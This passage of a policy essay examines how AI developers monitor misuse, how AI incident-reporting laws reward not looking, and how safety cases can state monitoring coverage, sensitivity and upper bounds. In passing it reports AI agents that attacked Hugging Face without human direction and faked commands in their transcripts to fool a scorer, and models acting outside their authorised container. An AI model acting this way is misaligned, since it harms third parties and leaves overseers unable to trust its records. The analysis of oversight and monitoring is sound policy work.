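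The game's players were individuals playing for small sums, and nobody could sue them. A company has stronger reasons not to know, but it also has many employees, any of whom might look anyway or complain that nobody is looking. The 40% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many AI developers avoid knowledge, but it does make it less plausible that only unusually dishonest people would.

Grossman's result is more useful for judging particular cases. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for eleven months without biological filters because of a setting that nobody had to reconsider. Leaving it unchanged was much like not clicking in the game, and is weak evidence of a wish not to know. A manager who switches off a working monitor is more like the 3%, and would need a good explanation. A regulator can make neglect easier to distinguish from a deliberate choice by requiring that monitoring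 be on by default and that a named person sign for each channel where it is off. Fewer channels would then go unmonitored through neglect, and there would be a record of who approved each remaining unmonitored channel.

The experimenters could measure ignorance because they had set the stranger's payments themselves. A regulator can do something similar by planting misuse, such as a series of requests that imitate a known attack, through ordinary accounts without telling the developer. It then knows how many cases the developer should have found in each channel, including channels that produce no logs. If the developer missed all of 30 planted cases, its monitoring would almost certainly be catching less than 10% of attacks like them. The regulator would need legal permission to send the requests and would have to keep any dangerous answers secure. Planted cases would show how well the developer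 looks for misuse, but not how much real misuse there is.

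## Laws that ask developers to monitor, keep logs and report

A regulator needs legal authority to plant test cases or collect coverage figures, and the AI laws passed so far give it little. Most require developers to report serious incidents, and some also require them to keep records or look for problems.

Suppose a thief uses a stolen API key to attack a hospital with a model's help. A developer with only a duty to report must tell the authorities once it learns of the attack, but it may never learn of it. With a duty to keep records, it would still have the thief's requests when the hospital's investigators asked for them. Only a duty to monitor would require it to run checks that might detect the thief before then. A developer that keeps no records and runs no checks can fully comply with a duty to report without reporting any incidents.

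### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains all three duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents after becoming aware of them. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

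Little of this is in effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. It came into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act from the logging rules, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before the new dates. Once the logging rules apply, a provider that fails to keep its logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

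Separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable ones to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The maximum fine is the same. The Act does not define "keep track of", and most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signing the Code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act.

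Measure 3.5 of the Code comes closest, among current rules for these models, to a duty to look for problems. Signatories agree to carry out "appropriate" monitoring after release to determine whether a model's risks are still acceptable. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving log analysis. If a signatory offers its own products built on the model, it has to monitor those too. Signatories also have to give outside evaluators free access to their models for the same purpose.

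The Code sets no minimum coverage, sampling rate or retention period for conversations. A developer that examines all its traffic and one that relies on a feedback form and a reward scheme could both claim to comply. The AI Office could still challenge the second developer by asking how a feedback form would reveal a user who was getting help with a weapon and had no reason to complain.

The Code's more exact rules on incidents add a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and require signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years. Signatories are also expected to check police reports, news coverage and research papers for incidents involving their models. A signatory therefore has some duty to learn of incidents from outside sources even if it stores no conversations.

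### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

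New York's legislators won a stricter reporting rule than Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she wanted California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they decide that it has occurred or learn facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has. It became law in March 2026, according to LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same deadline, with nearly the same trigger.

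| Law | What starts the clock | Time to report | Must keep records of use | Must look for incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Becoming aware of the incident | 2 to 15 days | Event logs, six months | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act and Code, most capable general-purpose models | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days | Incident records, five years | "Appropriate" monitoring | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
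| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | No | Only as its own framework promises | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | No | Only as its own framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | No | Only as its own framework promises, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

BillTrack50 is the source for the New York penalties and gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027. The reasonable-belief trigger is an improvement because a developer cannot delay its report by leaving an investigation unfinished, but the duty to report still begins only after the developer learns the facts.

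All three states define a critical safety incident so narrowly that official counts will probably be close to zero in most years. The definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers loss of control, or interference with a model's weights, if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction, which is conduct the definition includes, but nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion.

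The remaining type of incident occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that the agents did this when they faked some of the recorded commands in their transcripts. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scoring program. In any case, using a stolen key to break into a retail chain would not count.

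The state laws require monitoring only indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A developer that promises to monitor all its traffic but monitors only half is therefore in breach, whereas one that promises "risk-based monitoring" would probably comply however little it monitored. New York's law is a little stricter because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. It also has a section on rule-making, which the state's new AI office might use to require specific figures.

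The states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer cut its monitoring by 90% and then announced a sharp fall in dangerous misuse, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading even though the count of detected cases was accurate. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and one that published how much use it monitored alongside the count would face little legal risk.

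*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included outside evaluation and systems for reporting harm after release. California later adopted the reporting but left each developer to decide how to use outside evaluators. Illinois went further with what the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls the first state AI law in the US to require independent auditors.

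From 2028, each large developer in Illinois has to hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although it may forbid copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor's report has to describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, and the developer must publish a copy, with redactions. Readers might learn from it whether the auditor sampled transcripts or only read policies.

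The audit tests whether a developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks, publications and misleading statements, but not with the separate duty to report incidents. An auditor would therefore check monitoring against what the framework promised, and might have little to check if the framework is vague.

Protecting whistleblowers may do more to prevent chosen ignorance. All large developers in California and Illinois must let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously, and must pass those concerns to officers and directors at least every quarter. If an engineer had reported OpenAI's message board through such a channel in May, the company would have had to tell its leaders, though possibly not until after the July intrusion. An engineer outside the safety or incident teams might not qualify to use the channel.

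The public can also report incidents in all three states, which gives regulators a source that developers do not control. Agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. They will publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the laws requires the totals to include a measure of how much developers monitored, so a state could record few incidents because its developers had stopped monitoring.

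### Why a duty to report can reward not knowing

An article in The Next Web made this point about Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. OpenAI had just asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and Europe already had its own reporting rules. The article argued that each such duty "begins the moment a company knows", and that Anthropic had shown how expensive it is to find out.

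Economists have studied the same problem in companies that can test a product before selling it. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Matthews and Postlewaite compared mandatory disclosure of test results with voluntary disclosure. A seller can prove that it tested by showing the results, but it cannot easily prove that it did not. They found that mandatory disclosure can lead sellers not to test at all.

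Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe, and worth $100 to buyers, or unsafe, and worth $40. Buyers who can't tell which it is pay the average, $70. A test that is always right costs the seller $5.

| Rule | Price if the seller discloses nothing | Seller's average return from testing | Seller's return from not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure of results | $70 | $65 | $70 |
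| Voluntary disclosure, trusting buyers | $70 | $80 | $70 |
| Voluntary disclosure, sceptical buyers | $40 | $65 | $40 |

With compulsory disclosure, a seller with test results would have to show them, so buyers know that a silent seller has not tested and pay it $70. A seller that tests gets $100 half the time and $40 the other half, an average of $70, but spends $5 on the test. Sellers therefore earn $5 more on average by not testing.

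When disclosure is voluntary, a seller that tests can show good results and hide bad ones. If buyers still paid $70 for an undisclosed product, a seller that tested would get $100 or $70, which averages $80 after the cost of the test. Every seller would then test, and any that disclosed nothing would be hiding a bad result. Buyers who realized this would pay only $40 for an undisclosed product, and a seller would have to test and disclose good results to get $65 on average after the cost.

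So sellers as a group are $5 better off under the compulsory rule, because it lets them claim ignorance and be believed. Sceptical buyers pay what the product is worth on average under either rule. They gain from testing if they can act on the result, for example by not using an unsafe product near children. Other people whom the product might injure, who have no say in the price, also gain.

Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) relaxes the assumption that every seller can test cheaply. If testing is expensive for some sellers and buyers cannot tell which, silence could mean a bad result or no test, so buyers cannot punish it fully. Shavell still favoured making sellers disclose, partly because letting them hide bad results gives them too much reason to spend money on tests. Polinsky and Shavell were less sure in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure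 of Product Risks* (2012), on products that can injure people. They found that compulsory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to find out more, and either effect can be larger.

The problem is worse in AI monitoring than in these models. A seller in the example tests because a good result raises its price by $30. A developer that searches its logs and finds no misuse gains much less, because few customers pay extra for that news, and some pay for their logs not to be kept. A reporting duty alone is therefore weak, but making disclosure voluntary would be weaker still, because it would remove the duty without giving developers much reason to look.

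### Making ignorance less attractive

Regulators and customers can treat silence as bad news, as the buyers in the example eventually do. That works only if they know the developer could have looked and are suspicious enough. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), players who received no information from someone who could have disclosed it were not suspicious enough, and the people withholding it benefited. Silence is also harder to notice from an AI developer than from a shop. A developer that publishes a count of 12 misuse cases doesn't seem to be withholding anything, though it may have examined only 1% of its traffic.

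A law can also require monitoring directly, as the EU does in Article 72 and, more loosely, in the Code. It is hard to make such a requirement specific enough. If a law sets coverage at 100%, a developer can meet it with a classifier that recognises almost nothing, and a law that requires "appropriate" monitoring leaves somebody to judge what is appropriate. The auditors in Illinois could make that judgement if the law let them test how well a monitor works, as well as whether the developer followed its own framework.

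Another option is to treat a company as knowing what it should have known. American makers of consumer products must report certain dangers to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking reasonable care to look into complaints. It also assumes that information normally takes no more than five days to get from an employee who can recognize its importance to the person responsible for reporting. Neither the states' AI laws nor the EU's has an equally explicit rule. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not easily have relied on the fact that the team that saw its agents online in May was not the team that would have reported them. The rule would help less with a company that receives no complaints, and a developer that keeps no logs might receive none.

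Regulators can also be lenient with companies that find their own violations. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions. A company that meets every condition except the systematic audit can still have the punitive part reduced by 75%.

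Results from self-disclosure are mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies had disclosed with violations that the EPA had found itself, and the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. It seems more likely that companies disclosed the violations that cost them little than that they had few serious ones to find.

Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations later had better compliance and environmental performance. Those facilities may already have been better run, although the researchers took steps to make the comparison fair. Leniency therefore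 seems to work best alongside inspections, because a company that expects an inspection has more reason to disclose first.

Fines for AI developers are too small for leniency to change much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that its old logs contain a reportable incident, and expects that disclosing one would cost it $20 million in lost contracts. Searching the logs would cost it $2 million on average, before staff time, while waiving a $1 million fine would save it $100,000 on average. The states also do not fine developers for having an incident, only for failing to report it, misleading people or breaking their own frameworks. A promise that a self-reported incident could not be used in lawsuits might be worth more, but it would disadvantage victims.

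The EPA's policy also denies leniency for violations that a company found through monitoring the law already required. If AI laws copied that condition, developers would get no leniency for incidents they found through compulsory monitoring. Regulators would have to decide which searches to require and which to reward. Searches of old records, like those that revealed Anthropic's fourth incident and the access to the Medicare site, would be good candidates for a reward, since no current rule clearly requires them.

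### Chosen ignorance and missing evidence in court

The US Supreme Court set out when courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, copied everything except the cosmetic features and sold its version to American retailers. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's product, and he found no infringement.

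Pentalpha was liable for leading others to infringe the patent only if it knew that they were infringing. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that wilful blindness was enough. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly likely to be true and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha met both conditions, because its president knew that a fryer made for sale abroad would usually carry no American patent markings, and he offered no good reason for not telling the lawyer where the design came from. The Court rejected the lower court's weaker standard, which required only that a defendant ignore a known risk.

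These conditions are close to the narrow sense of strategic ignorance, and few of the AI cases come close to meeting them. A manager who is told that hackers are using a reseller channel and then orders the logging switched off would meet them, but a manager who never set up logging would not. Neither would OpenAI's on-call staff, who misjudged what they saw. No court seems to have ruled on whether a wilfully blind developer has "discovered" an incident under California's law or "learned facts" under New York's.

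Courts can also draw conclusions from missing evidence without proof of motive. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes companies liable for injuries from defective products whether or not they were at fault. A person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

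The order covers only evidence that the company has at its disposal. A developer that refuses to hand over a damaging log faces the presumption of a defect, while one that deleted the log after seven days may not. Two other rules partly close this gap. Under the first, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product without legally required logging equipment. For high-risk AI, this rule will start to matter when the AI Act's logging duties take effect in 2027 and 2028. Under the second, a court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

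Liability without fault should also weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell found that when firms have to pay for all the harm they cause, compulsory disclosure makes no difference, because a firm pays the same whether or not buyers know of the danger. But the directive compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it. A victim also has to link the harm to a particular model, which the recipient of a fraudulent email usually cannot do.

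US federal courts are more forgiving about lost records. A judge can tell a jury to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to a party only if that party should have preserved them for a lawsuit and lost them on purpose to keep them from the other side. A short retention period is normally safe if it was set before any lawsuit was expected.

### Data-protection limits on logs

A law that required developers to keep more data would run into limits in European privacy law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs to for a stated purpose, and may collect no more than that purpose requires. The maximum fine for a breach, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, is higher than the AI Act's for missing logs. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, especially data-protection law,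 provides otherwise.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everybody's communications, though not their content, for six months to two years to help the police. A law that made developers keep every prompt for the police would cover material that is much more private, so it would probably meet the same objection. A rule limited to flagged conversations, or to event logs without the text, would be easier to defend.

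The GDPR sets no fixed retention period and doesn't require companies to delete data as soon as possible. It allows a developer to keep conversations for a month to detect serious misuse if the developer can show that it needs them. A developer that cites the GDPR as the reason for a seven-day period has usually chosen that period itself. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether the supplier had to hold the conversations. Having the customer store them is one way to serve both privacy and misuse detection.

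It does require a company to document that choice. Companies must normally record how long they intend to keep each type of personal data, and assess risky processing before starting it. These documents date from the time of the decision, so they can help to establish a motive, and would be much more convincing than one written after the first critical news story. If a developer shortened its retention period for privacy reasons, the assessment should mention privacy, and a regulator could ask to see it.

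### Casar's questions to Anthropic

Privacy law has little bearing on a developer's own test records, so it did not prevent Anthropic from answering Congressman Greg Casar's questions about its July search. Officials who write to a company after an incident usually ask what happened, but Casar also asked what the company had monitored. He asked about the scope of the 141,006 runs, whether Anthropic had collected network logs for its test environments, and what it still did not know about each incident. He also asked for its rules for reporting incidents to its leaders and the government, and requested full answers by 15 September.

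His complaint about Anthropic's safeguards followed the same reasoning. He wrote that as long as the company withheld its logs, outsiders could not evaluate the claim that the protections on its released models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic had reason to be careful with the logs, since transcripts of successful attacks could help other attackers, but it could have let a few people read them under supervision.

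One of his questions was how often in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in. It would have been better to also ask what share of sessions Anthropic had examined, because its monitoring of internal use is uneven and a low count would be hard to interpret without that share.

Casar also could not compel an answer. A single member of Congress can write letters, but only the House or one of its committees can issue a subpoena. The states' laws would not have helped him much, because an incident report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The EU's AI Office could send Anthropic the same list with more force, because it can demand documents and information from the developer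 of a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer.

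## How a safety case can state how much was watched

The AI laws passed so far let a developer report its incidents without reporting how much it monitored. A developer could include this in a safety case, where each claim needs evidence, by stating what the evidence covers.

The developer of the imaginary service with 10 million conversations a month might claim that "serious misuse is rare in deployment". A weak safety case would support this claim with only the sentence "Monitoring found no incidents in September." That sentence could be true whether the developer had examined every conversation with a good monitor, examined 1% with a poor one, or switched its monitor off by accident. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control of AI from public information, recommends that readers check developers' safety disclosures as rigorously as any other interested party's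 account of itself. Here that means asking what the developer would have found if serious misuse had occurred.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Finding nothing is evidence of safety only if the developer would probably have found something on an unsafe service. The developer can calculate the strength of the evidence by comparing the possibility that the service had no harmful conversations in September with the possibility that it had 100.

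At 10% coverage and 50% sensitivity, the developer should find about five of the 100 harmful conversations. When detections are rare and independent, the chance of finding none is about e (2.718) to the power of minus the expected number, or 0.7% here. If the service had no harmful conversations, the developer would certainly find none, assuming its staff weed out false alarms, so finding none is 148 times as likely on the harmless service as on the harmful one. At 1% coverage, the developer has a 61% chance of finding none even on the harmful service, so finding none is only 1.65 times as likely on the harmless one.

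A reader who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should be 99% sure that the service is harmless at 10% coverage, but only 62% sure at 1%. A reader who started out thinking harm ten times as likely as no harm should be 94% sure that it is harmless at 10% coverage and 14% sure at 1%.

The figure of 148 depends on how much harm the comparison assumes. If the alternative is 10 harmful conversations instead of 100, even 10% coverage favours the harmless service by only 1.65 to 1. A safety case therefore has to state the level of harm it rules out.

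Animal-health authorities already state the level of disease their surveillance is designed to detect, which they call the design prevalence. The lower that level, the more surveillance they need to rule out disease at that level. According to *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country*, a country keeps its official status as free of bovine brucellosis, a cattle disease, if it can show that at least 99.8% of its herds are free of the disease. For classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, the EU has replaced the status "free" with "negligible risk". *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that freedom from disease cannot be proved absolutely, and that confidence depends on the sample size, the design prevalence and the accuracy of the test.

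The campaign to eradicate polio can check whether a place that reports no polio is really free of it. Polio can suddenly paralyse a child's limbs, but so can other illnesses, which keep occurring whether or not polio is present. Health workers look for every case of sudden paralysis and test stool samples for the virus. According to *New analytic approaches for analyzing and presenting polio surveillance data*, surveillance in regions where wild poliovirus still circulates is sensitive enough if it finds at least two non-polio cases a year per 100,000 children under 15. A district that reports no polio is probably free of it if it reports many other cases of paralysis, but has probably stopped looking if it reports no paralysis at all. The World Health Organization requires both working surveillance and three years without polio before it certifies a place as polio-free, according to *Evaluation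 of the Acute Flacid Paralysis (AFP) Surveillance System in Bikita District*.

AI monitors produce a similar background of harmless cases, such as the conversations about nuclear news that Anthropic's classifier flagged. If a channel normally produces 300 harmless flags a month and then produces 20, its monitor has probably broken or its coverage has fallen. Anthropic's contractor platforms produced no flags for eleven months, so this check would have exposed the fault in the first few weeks. A steady background rate shows that the monitor is running, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a careful attacker, because people with harmless questions don't try to hide them.

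### An upper bound after zero detections

A developer that finds nothing can also calculate how much misuse its search could have missed. If the expected number of detections is three, the chance of finding none is 5%. Any prevalence high enough to produce more than three expected detections would therefore have produced at least one more than 95% of the time. Setting expected detections to three in the counting formula therefore gives an upper bound on prevalence with 95% confidence:

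upper bound = 3 ÷ (conversations reviewed × sensitivity)

| Conversations reviewed at random | Sensitivity | Upper bound per million | Harmful conversations this allows in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 60 | 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 6 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 30 | 300 |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 0.6 | 6 |

A developer could define "rare" as fewer than 10 harmful conversations per million. If its review catches half of the harmful conversations it examines, the developer would need to review 600,000 random conversations and find no harmful ones to support that claim. To claim fewer than one per million, it would need to review 6 million and again find none.

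The bound reverses the incentive to review less that a raw count creates. A developer that cuts its sample from a million conversations to 100,000 will probably report fewer cases, but the bound it can state after finding none rises from 6 to 60 per million. Suppose one developer reviews 100,000 conversations and finds nothing, while a rival reviews a million and confirms five cases. The rival's best estimate is 10 per million and its upper bound is about 21, compared with 60 for the first developer, so the rival has the stronger claim to safety even though it reported more misuse.

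The formula assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every harmful conversation, but a jailbreak that gets past a monitor once will probably get past it again. If the monitor always catches half of the attack methods in a test and never catches the others, its measured sensitivity is 50%. A month without detections would then show that the methods it catches are rare, but the other methods could still be common.

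For the gravest harms, no bound of this type is low enough. Even if the developer examined all 10 million conversations, four harmful ones would all get past a monitor with 50% sensitivity one time in 16. If a single conversation could help somebody build a weapon, the safety case needs a different argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, base theirs on the effort needed to evade the safeguards:

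1. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team measures how long it takes to get the model to answer them.
2. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which it tests separately.
3. A model combines these times with estimates of how long a novice would persist, to work out how much the AI system adds to the risk.

The example safety case claims that the safeguards will stay in place and effective for as long as the model is in use. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release, including on black markets and social media, so the argument does not depend on a lack of alerts in the log. But the example is hypothetical and assumes that classifiers check every request, which a developer with an unmonitored channel could not assume.

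### Traffic that nobody examines

Now suppose that 2 million of the service's 10 million conversations go through a reseller that passes on no logs. The developer reviews a million random conversations from the other 8 million and finds none that are harmful. The bound of 6 per million applies only to those 8 million. For the service as a whole, the worst case is just over 20%, because the evidence doesn't rule out that every conversation at the reseller is harmful.

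Nobody would believe that, but the number shows that the developer has to supply an argument about the reseller's traffic where it has no data. The result depends heavily on what the argument can support:

| Assumption about the unexamined 20% | Upper bound for the whole service, per million |
|---|---|
| Misuse is no more common than in the rest | 6 |
| Misuse is at most 10 times as common | 17 |
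| Misuse is at most 100 times as common | 125 |
| None | 200,005 |

A developer could defend the first assumption by showing that the reseller vets its customers, or that the same customers caused no trouble when the developer could still see their traffic. Vetting does not address stolen keys. Past behaviour is even weaker evidence if customers chose the reseller because it keeps no records. Scans that a random sample of customers run on their own stored conversations would be better evidence.

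Animal-health researchers handle uneven surveillance with scenario trees, which *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes as the reference method. They divide the population into groups with different risks, estimate the chance of detection in each group, and combine these estimates into the whole system's chance of detecting an infection. In the reseller example, the developer has a 99% chance of finding at least one of 100 harmful conversations if they are spread evenly across all traffic. The chance falls to 46% if 90 of them go through the reseller. A single figure for the whole service could hide this difference, so the safety case should give the chance for each channel.

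Scenario trees can also account for infection that arrives after the checks are done. A developer might be 95% sure in September that nobody is running a serious misuse campaign on its service. If a new campaign has a 5% chance of starting each month and the developer stops looking, its confidence should fall to 90% after one month and 70% after six. A safety case therefore needs an expiry date for this kind of evidence.

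The claim about rare misuse, with its conditions, might then read:

- In September, serious misuse made up fewer than 10 per million of the conversations in the app and the API.
- The developer reviewed a random million of those 8 million conversations, and its staff confirmed no cases.
- The monitor caught 100 of 200 test cases written by outsiders. Allowing for chance, its sensitivity is probably at least 43%, which gives an upper bound of 7 per million.
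- The claim does not cover the 2 million conversations at the reseller, or misuse that is visible only across several conversations.
- The claim lapses at the end of December. It lapses sooner if the monthly sample falls below 700,000, or if the developer changes the monitor without testing it again.

This is less reassuring than "no incidents", and a sales department would not like it. But a regulator could check every line.

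### Measuring what a monitor misses

Every bound above depends on the monitor's sensitivity, which outsiders rarely know. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested several commercial systems that screen AI conversations for misuse, but not the monitors that Anthropic and other large developers built for themselves, because those were not accessible. It found no public evaluations of them either. Developers and regulators can estimate sensitivity in several ways, but each can go wrong.

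The most direct way to estimate a monitor's sensitivity is to plant staged misuse and count how much of it the monitor flags. More cases give a more precise estimate. If the monitor catches 10 of 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, whereas catching 100 of 200 narrows the range to between 43% and 57%. The method assumes that the planted cases resemble real misuse and that neither the monitor nor the staff can tell them apart. It fails when attackers use methods the testers did not think of. Long campaigns also take a lot of work to imitate, so a test is likely to contain too many single requests and too few slow operations.

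In a random prevalence sample, reviewers examine randomly chosen conversations, whether or not the monitor flagged them, and count how many are harmful and how many of those the monitor missed. This doesn't require anyone to guess what attackers will do. Meta and YouTube have published similar estimates for posts and videos that break their rules. The method assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they read it and that every conversation has some chance of selection.

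The main weakness of random sampling is that it requires a lot of reading when harm is rare. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 100,000 users would contain about 150 of them. But if one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one on average, and reading the sample at a minute per conversation would take one person about ten months. Over-sampling suspicious conversations, as Pinterest does with posts, reduces the reading, but only if the suspicion scores detect the type of misuse in question.

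User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release and reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues use the case to argue for permanent public reporting systems in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026), but they note that social media favours problems that make entertaining posts. They also accept that reports cannot show how common a problem is without usage data.

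The method assumes that whoever notices the harm has a reason to report it. That is reasonable for flattery or bad medical advice but mostly false for misuse, where the equivalent reports come from victims, the police and security researchers.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates a monitor's sensitivity from victims' reports and, roughly, how many cases both sources missed. Suppose a developer's monitor finds 40 cases of misuse in a year and outsiders report 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The monitor found 40% of the outsiders' cases, so the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two sources together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 remain unknown. With so few cases on both lists, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 130.

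The estimate assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than the rest to be on the second. Conspicuous cases usually break this assumption. Suppose there were 150 attacks, 50 noisy and 100 quiet. The monitor finds 60% of the noisy attacks and 10% of the quiet ones, while outsiders find 50% and 5%. The two lists would still contain 40 and 30 cases, but about 15 or 16 would be on both. The formula would give a total of about 77, roughly half the true number.

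Missed matches between the lists have the opposite effect. If staff failed to notice that four of the 12 shared cases were on both lists, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. This is a serious risk with AI because a victim usually reports a break-in without knowing which account or model the attacker used.

*Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* applied the method to polio surveillance in Italy's Marche region. This is useful because Italy's last home-grown polio case was in 1982, so a count of polio cases can no longer show whether anyone is looking for them.

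### What to report beside a count

Polio reports show how to present this information. *Surveillance To Track Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists the quality of each country's surveillance in the same row as its confirmed cases. Angola had no confirmed cases in 2021 and met both national targets for surveillance, but only 46.7% of its people lived in areas that met both. In Benin the share was 97%, and the country found three cases of polio caused by strains derived from the oral vaccine. The row lets readers see that Angola's zero is weak evidence that the country had no polio.

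National averages can hide gaps too. *Progress Toward Polio Eradication* reports that Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo met the surveillance targets nationally and in most provinces, although health workers had serious trouble reaching parts of the population. An overall monitoring figure for an AI system can likewise hide a reseller whose traffic isn't logged.

An AI developer could publish a similar table. The example below uses the same service after its quiet September. It assumes 50% sensitivity for both the app and the API, so its bounds are slightly lower than cautious ones would be.

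| Channel | Conversations | Reviewed at random | Logs kept | Tested sensitivity | Last change to monitoring | Confirmed cases | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 6 million | 750,000 | 30 days | 50% | March | 0 | 8 |
| API | 2 million | 250,000 | 30 days | 50% | August | 0 | 24 |
| Reseller | 2 million | 0 | None | Untested | Opened in June | None possible | None |

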